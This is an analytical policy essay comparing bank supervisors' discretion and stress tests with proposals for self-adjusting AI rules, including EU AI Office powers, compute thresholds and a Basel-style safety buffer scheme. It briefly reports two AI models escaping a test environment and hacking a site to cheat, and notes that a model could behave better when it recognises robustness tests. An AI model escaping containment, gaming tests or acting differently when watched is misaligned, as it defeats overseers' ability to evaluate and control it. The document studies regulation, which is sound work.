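A supervisor can also refuse to approve an internal model, or approve it with conditions. Suppose a bank's model produces €40 billion of risk-weighted assets and the supervisor thinks the figure is too low. The supervisor can make the bank add 10% to the figure until the bank fixes the model, which raises its capital requirement by €320 million if the requirement is 8% of risk-weighted assets. The ECB's review of internal models raised requirements partly in this way.

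The third tool is the stress test. Each year the Fed invents a new recession scenario, runs its own models on large banks' data and projects how far each bank's capital ratio would fall. The bank's stress capital buffer is that fall plus a year of planned dividends, and must be at least 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's ratio would fall from 12% to 9% and its dividends would use up another 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%. Because the scenario changes each year, the Fed can test for a danger that no rule mentions.

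The first of these tests was also the fastest. The US Treasury announced it on 10 February 2009, during the financial crisis, and supervisors published the results on 7 May. Basel III, by comparison, did not begin to apply until 2013. The supervisors told ten of the 19 largest American bank holding companies to raise a total of $75 billion. The American agencies put more than 150 examiners, analysts and economists on the test. The Treasury promised to supply any capital that the banks could not raise privately, which made it much safer to publish bad news about a bank.

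### Two sets of examiners, the same banks

Supervisors who apply the same rules can reach different judgements. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, measured this in the United States, where state-licensed banks have both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Fed or the FDIC. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* put their number at roughly 5,000.

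Examiners visit a bank, read its loan files and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. The rating covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to meet withdrawals) and sensitivity to market risk. A worse rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premium and can stop it from opening branches or buying other banks.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Comparing ratings across different banks would be misleading, because banks can choose their licence and may pick the supervisor that suits them. But after a 1994 law, state and federal examiners began taking turns at the same bank, every 12 or 18 months depending on its size. The timetable did not depend on the bank's health, so federal examiners had no reason to arrive systematically in its worse years.

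Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by upgrading more often. The gap was largest in the management rating, which leaves the most room for judgement. After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios, so the stricter ratings seem to have changed what banks did.

Agarwal and colleagues found that banks with a larger gap between their state and federal ratings were more likely to get into severe trouble later, which suggests that the state examiners were too lenient rather than the federal examiners too harsh. They also found more bank failures in states with more lenient supervisors, but this is weaker evidence, since a bad local economy could cause both the failures and the leniency. The study mostly covers small banks that were in good condition at their last examination, so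 the gap may be a different size at the largest banks.

State supervisors were more lenient where local unemployment was higher, and where they had less money and fewer trained staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there. Leniency when unemployment is high is a serious problem for anyone relying on discretion, because that is when banks are most likely to need correcting. Supervisors may have feared that a strict rating would cut lending in a town already losing jobs.

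### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited their money there. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure, published in April 2023, records in unusual detail what supervisors knew and when they acted.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
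| From 2017 | The bank exceeds its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk, on and off |
| February 2021 | The Fed moves it into a group of larger banks with stricter supervision |
| May 2021 | Supervisors give its liquidity the best possible rating |
| November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings about weak liquidity management |
| May 2022 | They issue three findings about governance and risk management |
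| July 2022 | The bank begins to fail its own liquidity stress tests |
| August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade it for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | They issue a finding that its interest-rate models are unreliable |
| 10 March 2023 | California's bank regulator closes it |

Supervisors first downgraded the bank nine months after issuing the liquidity findings, and it failed seven months later. They spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to fix its problems, but had not delivered it when the bank failed. The bank then had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. It lost more than $40 billion of deposits on 9 March and expected to lose over $100 billion the next day.

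Supervisors had noticed interest-rate weaknesses in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations but had only mentioned them or given written advice. In April 2022 the bank got around its breached limit by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money there, instead of reducing the risk.

Understaffing explains some of the delay. About eight people supervised the bank until early 2021, and examiners at that level often had little experience of large, complex firms. But the new team had 20 people and found serious liquidity weaknesses within its first year. It did not treat interest-rate risk as a major problem until late 2022. According to the review, the team kept collecting evidence and looking for consensus even after it found weaknesses. The bank had received a satisfactory rating in July 2021, and staff doubted whether they could reasonably change it a few months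 later. Fed officials in Washington had also postponed the bank's first ratings under the large-bank system by six months, and supervisors did not want to seem to be applying large-bank standards early.

The Fed was reviewing its own conduct, and Michael Barr, who led the review as vice chair for supervision, favoured stricter rules. The review's criticism of the Fed's 2019 loosening of rules therefore calls for more caution than the dates it reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also concluded that supervisors had been too slow to move from findings to stronger action. Neither agency could show that an earlier downgrade would have saved the bank, but a downgrade would have given the bank's directors more time and a stronger reason to reduce the risk.

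### Making stress tests more predictable

Discretion can also be hard for firms to predict. Goldman Sachs's stress capital buffer fell from over 6% to 3.4% after the 2025 test, and the bank is unlikely to have become that much safer in a year. Banks could not see the full models behind these figures, although the results determined how many billions of dollars of capital they needed.

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would change its stress tests, and banking groups sued it the same month, arguing that it should have to consult the public on the test scenarios, as it does on a new rule. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reports that the Fed cited recent changes in administrative law and wanted requirements to vary less from year to year. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that Michelle Bowman,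 the Fed's current vice chair for supervision, regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

The Fed's board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). The Fed must now invite public comment every year on the scenarios and on important changes to its models. From 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of the bank's last two stress test results. The Fed estimates that the changes will reduce the year-to-year movement in requirements by about half without significantly affecting their total (Anadolu Ajansı, *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı*, 2026).

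Averaging alone could produce a reduction of that size. Without averaging, the buffer changes each year by the difference between this year's result and last year's. Averaging two years' results makes the change half the difference between this year's result and the one from two years ago. If results vary at random around a fixed level, the one-year and two-year differences are equally large on average, so averaging halves the typical change in the buffer.

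However, averaging smooths real changes in risk as well as random ones. If a bank takes on more risk and its result rises from 3% to 5%, its buffer rises only to 4% in the first year. It reaches 5% a year later if the bank is still taking the same risks.

Public comment also adds delay. According to Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the 2025 proposal would have the Fed publish draft scenarios by 15 October, allow at least 30 days for comments and publish the final version by 15 February. The test results normally come out in June, so the Fed would have to settle most of a scenario eight months before the results instead of about four. The Fed would also have to seek comment on any model change that moved a bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1. It could still make smaller corrections without seeking comment.

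Barr, who had stepped down as vice chair but stayed on the board, cast the only vote against the final rules. He had given ten objections to the draft in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He argued that the models would fall behind because every important change would have to go through a long public process. Banks would complain about models that were too strict but not about those that were too lenient, so the comments would push requirements down over time, a "one-way ratchet". He also warned that banks could study the published models and buy assets whose risk the models understated. If many bought the same assets, the test itself would create a new danger. Barr added that the Fed could not make the models secret again if disclosure turned out badly.

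Barr estimated that the new models for loans, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion of capital, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a new model of banks' income to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model relies on figures that banks estimate themselves.

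Most of these warnings remain predictions, but consultation has already delayed the Fed's updates to banks' stress capital buffers. In February 2026 it kept all the buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that the public had commented on (Federal Reserve, 2026). It still tested 32 banks that year, with largely unchanged models, but the results did not alter their buffers. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected to freezing the buffers at "outdated levels", which reflect the banks' balance sheets at the end of 2024.

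The Fed had not always used its freedom well. Its main stress-test scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed very low or falling interest rates, but rising rates were the actual danger to Silicon Valley Bank and several other banks. Silicon Valley Bank was not yet part of the stress tests. Someone outside the Fed might have pointed out the problem with the scenarios if the Fed had asked for public comment. Public comment could help regulators recognize risks, even though it slows their decisions, provided that people other than banks take part.

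*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by 鲍, quotes Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules. Appel, a former Fed official, suggested that the Fed stop using the stress test to set capital requirements and keep it as a flexible way to find weaknesses and make banks correct them. This would remove much of the legal case for public comment. It would also leave supervisors to follow up each weakness themselves, which is where they failed with Silicon Valley Bank.

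### Guidance that took 15 years to replace

Supervisors also use guidance to shape their decisions about individual banks, and they can rewrite it without a legislature. In April 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance on how banks should manage "model risk", the danger of losing money by relying on a faulty or misused model. Kelly's *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle* reports that they replaced that guidance 15 years later, on 17 April 2026.

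The 15 years overstate the lag, because the 2011 text was broad. Under it, banks were to test whether a model worked, have someone independent check it and monitor its results, whether the model used machine learning or older statistical methods. The 2026 guidance, issued more than three years after ChatGPT's release, leaves a gap for newer systems. It defines a model as a complex method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", so it covers an AI system that estimates a borrower's default probability. It doesn't cover generative AI that drafts a loan assessment or AI agents that carry out a series of tasks, unless they produce such estimates. Regulators are to deal with these systems separately.

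A technical reason for treating them differently is that a bank can compare a default estimate with later defaults but has no equally simple way to check a written assessment. Kelly, a consultant and former regulator, argues that much of the established practice still applies, such as attacking a system to find its weaknesses before use and monitoring it afterwards. If so, the regulators could have issued basic advice while they worked on the harder questions.

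The new guidance also gives supervisors less room for discretion, because they will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it. They must point to a broken law or an unsafe practice. Kelly welcomes the flexibility and expects less box-ticking. However, an examiner who is worried about a model has to build a stronger case before acting, and building a case is what delayed supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank.

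### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission gained similar powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, which it exercises through the AI Office. Until then, the Office could only ask for cooperation.

| Power | What it allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demanding documents and other information from a provider | None announced, though a request need not be public |
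| Evaluation | Testing a model directly or through outside experts, if necessary with access to its source code | None announced |
| Designation | Applying the systemic-risk duties to a model below the compute threshold | Some websites report designations but cite no Commission decision |
| Alert from the scientific panel | Warning the AI Office about a model, which can lead to an evaluation or designation | None announced |
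| Corrective measures | Requiring a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

The powers build on one another. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The AI Office can then ask the provider for information. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing such a request is itself punishable, so a company cannot safely stall by not answering. If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a risk only if the evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.

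The Commission can designate a model below the threshold after weighing criteria such as its size, training data, test results and number of users. For instance, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The reports of designations are weak evidence that the Commission has used this power. It has to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, so a real designation should eventually appear there. But the Office may have sent several information requests without making them public.

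Four months is too short to call the Office reluctant. An investigation of this kind usually begins with private questions, and the companies may have answered them. But the Office had an obvious incident to investigate from the start. In July, two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test, days before the Office could compel a company to explain such an event. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called the incident the first documented case of its kind.

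The Commission has moved faster against AI systems under an older law. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act, within about a month of public outrage over sexualised images made by X's chatbot, Grok. The Commission already had the legal powers and a team familiar with the company, and the evidence was public. But opening an investigation is only the first step, and it did not force X to change anything.

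### Information, staff and willingness to act

In 2009, supervisors had detailed data from every bank, a large staff and political support for publishing bad results. State examiners often lacked staff and worried about the local economy. The second team supervising Silicon Valley Bank had enough information and people to find serious weaknesses, but hesitated to act on them. Supervisors therefore need information and staff to use their discretion quickly, but having both does not guarantee that they will.

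The AI Office is short of staff by comparison. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates advanced models, while the Fed had 20 people supervising Silicon Valley Bank alone. Epoch AI's incomplete count of models above the threshold included 12 developers, which would give the unit about three people per developer. Outside experts can help with the testing, but staff still have to decide which model to examine, judge the company's answers and defend the decision in court.

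The Office can get more information than it could before August, because it can now demand documents. But it has to know what to ask for, and a developer's own tests may miss the danger.

The Commission's willingness to restrict a model is the hardest factor to predict. Most leading developers are American, and the US government has threatened trade retaliation over EU digital rules. The Commission would make the decision and also negotiates on trade, so its two roles could conflict. State bank supervisors who worried about local jobs faced a milder version of this conflict.

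Legislators can try to stop supervisors from hesitating by making action compulsory. After a wave of American bank failures, Congress passed a law in 1991 that requires supervisors to restrict a bank's dividends and growth when its capital falls below set levels. But the law depends on a capital ratio that may not reflect a bank's risks. Silicon Valley Bank's official ratio was comfortably above those levels until the week it failed, so the law never required its supervisors to act.

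## Proposals for AI rules that adjust by formula or on a schedule

The 1991 law fixes in advance what American supervisors must do when a bank's capital ratio falls too low. Several researchers want similar rules for AI, which would change by formula or on a schedule, without a new political argument each time. The case for this rests mostly on arguments about design. No government has run such a scheme for general-purpose AI, and the little evidence available comes from American bank rules and AI medical devices.

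### Dollar thresholds that rise with the economy

The Federal Reserve applies stricter rules to banks with at least $100 billion of assets and adds requirements at $250 billion and $700 billion, levels it set in 2019. *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报, reports that banks say crossing the $100 billion level can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year. As prices and output rise, a bank can cross that level without growing relative to the economy.

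The Fed is developing a proposal to index the dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years. According to EconoTimes, Bowman told Congress on 1 December that some of these thresholds had not changed for four decades. The proposal would not change thresholds that Congress wrote into law.

The choice of index makes a large difference. Suppose prices rise by 3% a year and output by 2%. After ten years, a $100 billion threshold would reach $134 billion if it followed prices and $164 billion if it followed nominal GDP, the value of output at current prices. A bank that started with $90 billion and grew at the same rate as nominal GDP would have $147 billion, so it would cross the threshold tied to prices but not the one tied to GDP.

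*Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Christopher J. Waller* (2026) argued for indexing bank capital rules to GDP, because what matters is a bank's size relative to the economy. Waller, a Fed governor, gave the example of Bank of America, which was the world's largest bank in 1930 with assets of $6 billion, about what a community bank has today. He objected that other capital proposals used a consumer price index, about half of which consists of housing, transport and food.

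Waller's reasoning is good as long as the original threshold was right. Indexing to GDP would raise the Fed's thresholds by 41.8%, and the lowest to about $142 billion, according to *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*. Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion in assets when it failed in 2023, would have been below that threshold.

This trigger is hard to manipulate because no bank can push up national GDP to escape a rule. A bank can still keep its assets just below the threshold, and the industry can lobby over the choice of index. The FDIC proposed indexing its own thresholds in July 2025 and finalized the change that November, according to the ABA Banking Journal, a bank lobby's magazine. American Banker's *FDIC proposes indexing thresholds, rescinds Biden ILC rule* reported that under the proposal the thresholds could only go up, even if prices fell.

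Indexing a threshold removes the recognition and decision stages of revision lag, but only for the threshold's value. If asset size stopped being a good sign of danger, the formula would still keep updating the asset threshold.

### Compute thresholds that follow the frontier

A five-year schedule is adequate for rules based on bank size. If nominal GDP grows by 5% a year, it rises by 28% in five years. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so it rises by 28% in about eight weeks, and an index for AI would have to adjust almost continuously.

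The usual suggestion is a threshold that rises with the largest training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, says the 10²⁶ threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a few systems. Kumar and Manning forecast that 81 models will exceed a fixed 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. If the threshold covered models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, they expect it to catch only 14 to 16 new models a year, a number a regulator could plan its staffing around.

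If the threshold rises with the largest training run, models can drop out of the rules without becoming safer. The largest known run in July 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold at a tenth of that would have been 5 × 10²⁵. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, the threshold would have passed 10²⁶ about five months later. The stricter rules would then have stopped applying to a model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations while many people were still using it.

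A regulator could instead measure the distance from the frontier in time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a 12-month threshold, but acknowledges that any single threshold has problems and that lawmakers should be able to change it. It gives pre-training compute as an example of a proxy going wrong. Pre-training is the first stage of training and was once the dominant one, but later training by trial and reward has since become more important, as has the computing done when a model is used. An index of pre-training compute would therefore have become less informative even if it had been kept up to date.

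When a rule sets its threshold in dollars of training cost, the amount of compute needed to reach it rises automatically as chips get cheaper. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a threshold of $100 million, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A fixed dollar threshold would still fall further below the cost of the most advanced models over time, because developers also keep spending more.

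All these versions are easier to manipulate than GDP. The developer with the largest run sets the threshold for everyone, so if it exaggerates its compute, its smaller models may fall below it. If it keeps a run secret, the threshold stays too low. Ansari adds that no jurisdiction has a technical way to check whether developers have avoided a threshold through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) or by spreading training across reporting boundaries.

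### Fixed reviews with an emergency path

People have to decide when to replace the measure itself, and a scheduled review makes them consider it. The calculation of the review interval does not allow for sudden jumps, so a regulator also needs an emergency trigger.

ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC proposes tying agency regulatory thresholds to inflation* (2025) reported that, under its indexing proposal, the FDIC would adjust its thresholds every two years, but could act in the year between if prices had risen by more than 8% since the last adjustment. American inflation has gone that high only once in the past four decades, in 2022, so the early adjustment would be for emergencies.

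Copying this for AI would take care. Suppose a regulator reviewed its compute threshold every two years, with an emergency review whenever the largest training run had grown tenfold since the last review. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, it would grow tenfold in about 17 months, so the emergency review would always come before the scheduled one. The regulator would in effect have a 17-month schedule that it had not staffed for.

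Serious incidents or unexpected abilities would be a better emergency trigger, but developers usually learn of these first and can delay a report or describe the incident narrowly. Letting outside experts demand a review would make the trigger harder to game. Either way, a review shortens only the recognition stage, not the other two. The European Commission had to review its high-risk list every year, but its first review took 21 months and changed nothing.

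### Approving a product's changes in advance

The maker of an AI system that reads scans can improve it by retraining it, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission for a significant change to an authorised device. In 2019 the FDA suggested letting manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the final guidance came out in 2024, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

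According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a plan must describe the changes, state how the manufacturer will test them and what results they must achieve, and assess their benefits and risks.

There is some evidence that such proposals are used in practice. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the original's targets for both detecting the disease and ruling it out. It also had to do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients, and no patient's data could appear in both training and testing.

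Most manufacturers have not taken up the option. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (17%) had such a plan, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The count doesn't show how many manufacturers went on to use their plans, or whether patients benefited.

The manufacturer decides when to make a change and runs the tests, so it could look for favourable data. To guard against this, the FDA approves the method and the pass mark before anyone knows the results. Changes included in the plan need no further FDA decision, but unforeseen changes take as long as before.

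Advance approval suits a device with one purpose, whose answers doctors can eventually check, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list the abilities its next training run will produce. Advance approval might still work for narrower changes, such as an update to the filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, if the new filter passed an agreed test.

### Learning from companies' tests

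Unforeseen problems often show up first in a company's own testing. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at the AI Office, describe in *MARLA* how such findings could reach the people who write the EU's rules. The name stands for five stages: map, assess, report, learn and adapt. A company maps a legal duty onto something it can test, then runs the test and reports the results. Regulators combine the lessons from many companies and adapt their guidance, the technical standards or, as a last resort, the law.

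In one pilot, the researchers tested a Luxembourg bank's chatbot for bias. They planned to cover seven customer characteristics, such as country of origin, but expanded the list to eleven with help from customer-facing staff. In thousands of test runs, they found no open discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filter refused some requests that mentioned one community and accepted nearly identical requests that mentioned another. The bank decided to correct this. The law did not require it to report the finding, so other banks with the same problem might never have heard of it.

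The second pilot involved an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps companies assess data-protection risks. It took place in a regulatory sandbox, where a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision. The start-up had to pay for all the computing, which limited the number of tests. If that is typical, regulators will learn mostly about problems at companies that can afford more testing.

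Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that the pilots had no comparison group and so do not show that MARLA improved anything. They also cite Hilary Allen's review of ten years of financial sandboxes, which found limited evidence that benefits to the participating firms led to better regulation.

MARLA has no automatic trigger. A regulator changes a rule if it decides that enough reports support the change, and companies influence that decision by choosing what to test and disclose. The scheme could shorten the recognition stage, but the later stages would stay slow. Buscemi and colleagues estimate that a company can change its practices in days or weeks and a national authority can change its guidance in months, while EU standards and laws take years. The scheme also fits general-purpose models poorly, because the AI Office supervises them directly, with no national authorities in between to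 collect and compare the evidence.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose leaving much of the updating of AI rules to private companies. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete on methods and price, and the government would audit them and could withdraw their licences.

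A private regulator could change its tests as soon as it saw a reason to, without going through a legislature or a public consultation. This would shorten all three stages for the detailed methods, though the government would still have to update the required outcomes.

The obvious risk is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before 2008, when banks paid for the ratings of the mortgage securities they created. The government's audits are supposed to prevent this, and they could work for frequent harms such as fraud, where a lenient regulator's clients would soon have worse records. They would work much less well for catastrophes, because even a lenient regulator's clients could go years without causing one.

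### Safety buffers modelled on Basel III

The most detailed proposal, in Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), borrows directly from bank regulation. It is an early-warning system for models that developers use internally. Companies often use their most capable models before releasing them, and few rules cover that use.

The system has two layers. In the first, company staff and outside researchers report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government coordinator. The coordinator passes each report to a group of specialists who already have a plan for that kind of problem. In the second, three measures determine how strict the controls on a model must be.

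The first measure is effective compute-at-risk, an estimate of how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

- C is the model's effective training compute.
- A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry so far.
- R is its reach, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most widely deployed model.

The second is the number of hours that testers have spent attacking the model to find weaknesses, weighted by the quality of the testing:

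CRTH = Σ (h × ι × α)

- h is the number of hours worked by each tester.
- ι is the tester's independence from the developer, up to 1.
- α is the tester's access, from 0.2 for someone who can only send the model ordinary requests to 1 for someone who can examine its internals.

The third is an alignment robustness score from 0 to 1, which reflects how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and during long tasks. Mehta defines it in words, without a formula.

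A model with high compute-at-risk, little testing or a low robustness score needs a larger buffer. In banking a buffer is capital, but here it is a set of controls, such as cutting the model off from networks, limiting its tools, slowing its deployment or requiring independent audits.

Mehta's example is an invented research agent with 3 × 10²⁶ operations of training compute. The best estimates are 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which give a compute-at-risk of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the coordinator uses the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25. The result is 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the 5 × 10²⁵ at which the strictest tier starts. In that tier a model needs 1,000 weighted hours of testing:

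| Tester | Hours worked | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The agent also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75. It therefore loses write access to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit, and the company may not give it more users or tools.

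The thresholds and weights are illustrative, but the result depends heavily on them. Mehta attributes the agent's placement in the strictest tier to the partial disclosure of its tools, which widens the range for autonomy. Yet even if the coordinator knew that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the top of the range for reach would still give 5.25 × 10²⁵, and the agent would stay in that tier. The developer could also make up the missing 412 hours with another 1,373 hours of work by its own staff, about nine people for a month. The low independence weight given to staff work makes this more expensive but does not prevent it, so the scheme relies on the separate requirement for an independent evaluation.

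### Tightening when capabilities surge

Mehta would also tighten the buffers for every leading developer when the industry advances unusually fast, and relax them when it slows. The coordinator would be guided by a "capability surge index", which measures recent growth in compute-at-risk across the leading developers. It would also consider results from tests of dangerous abilities and the rate of improvement on standard tasks. The index would have the same role as the credit-to-GDP gap has in setting the countercyclical buffer, so the coordinator would have to respond to it publicly but could depart from it. If a model crossed a danger level declared in advance, controls could tighten at once.

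The index is flawed because it measures autonomy relative to the industry's leader, so the leader scores 1 however autonomous its models become. The main index would therefore not reflect a surge in autonomy that needed no extra compute, and only the supplementary inputs could show it. Older models would also appear to become safer. If the leader's autonomy doubled, the research agent's autonomy score would halve, and its compute-at-risk would drop from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵, taking it out of the strictest tier although the agent itself had not changed.

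Relaxing the controls is also harder to justify than in banking. Authorities release a bank's capital buffer so that the bank can absorb losses and keep lending, whereas a slowdown in AI progress doesn't make a dangerous model any safer. Mehta's reason for relaxing the controls is partly political, since rules that visibly loosen in calm periods may be more likely to survive a change of government.

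Developers would supply much of the data and have a strong incentive to skew it. Mehta proposes a version of the output floor to address this. Any trained evaluator could use standard tables to score autonomy and reach, and developers would publish the standard result next to their own. Outsiders could audit the scores, with penalties for serious misreporting. This would limit optimistic scoring by companies, but it would not help if a model recognised the robustness tests and behaved better during them.

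If the data were reliable, the scheme would shorten the recognition stage and almost eliminate the decision stage for controls on a single model. The formulas would still go out of date. Mehta proposes reviewing the reporting categories at least once a year, with an emergency path for new kinds of risk. The system would start as a voluntary pilot because the American agencies that would run it have no power to require reports.

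### Measures that look more exact than they are

Mehta lists several limits to the comparison with Basel. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor can check one figure against the others, but there is no similar check for an AI model's capabilities. Investors and lenders constantly adjust the prices they charge a bank as they reassess its risk, and no market does this for the safety of an AI developer. AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, so supervisors have less time for judgement than they do in a credit cycle, which lasts several years. If the buffers fail, a central bank can lend to solvent banks in a panic, whereas nobody can undo the spread of a misaligned system.

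These differences lead to the most serious objection, which Mehta states: the measures could give false assurance. They are estimates built on other estimates, and ratios and tiers could make them look as rigorous as bank capital without the conditions that make bank capital work. A company could cite a robustness score of 0.76 as proof that its model was safe, when nobody knows whether models that score 0.76 cause less harm than models that score 0.62.

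Mehta replies that the proposal borrows the function of the Basel rules, not their form. The measures are a starting point for pilot tests to calibrate or disprove. In staged emergencies, such as an insider trying to steal a model, the organisers would record how quickly people noticed the problem, reported it and contained it.

The reply is convincing for a pilot in which the scores have no legal effect. But the exercises would mainly test how well people respond, and a fast response does not show that the scores identify the dangerous models. Showing that would require records of how models with different scores later behaved, which do not exist yet. Until they do, a regulator could let a bad score add controls without letting a good score remove any. Developers would then gain less from scores that make their models look safer than they are, but they would also lose the loosening of controls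 in calm periods that Mehta thinks would maintain political support for the scheme.
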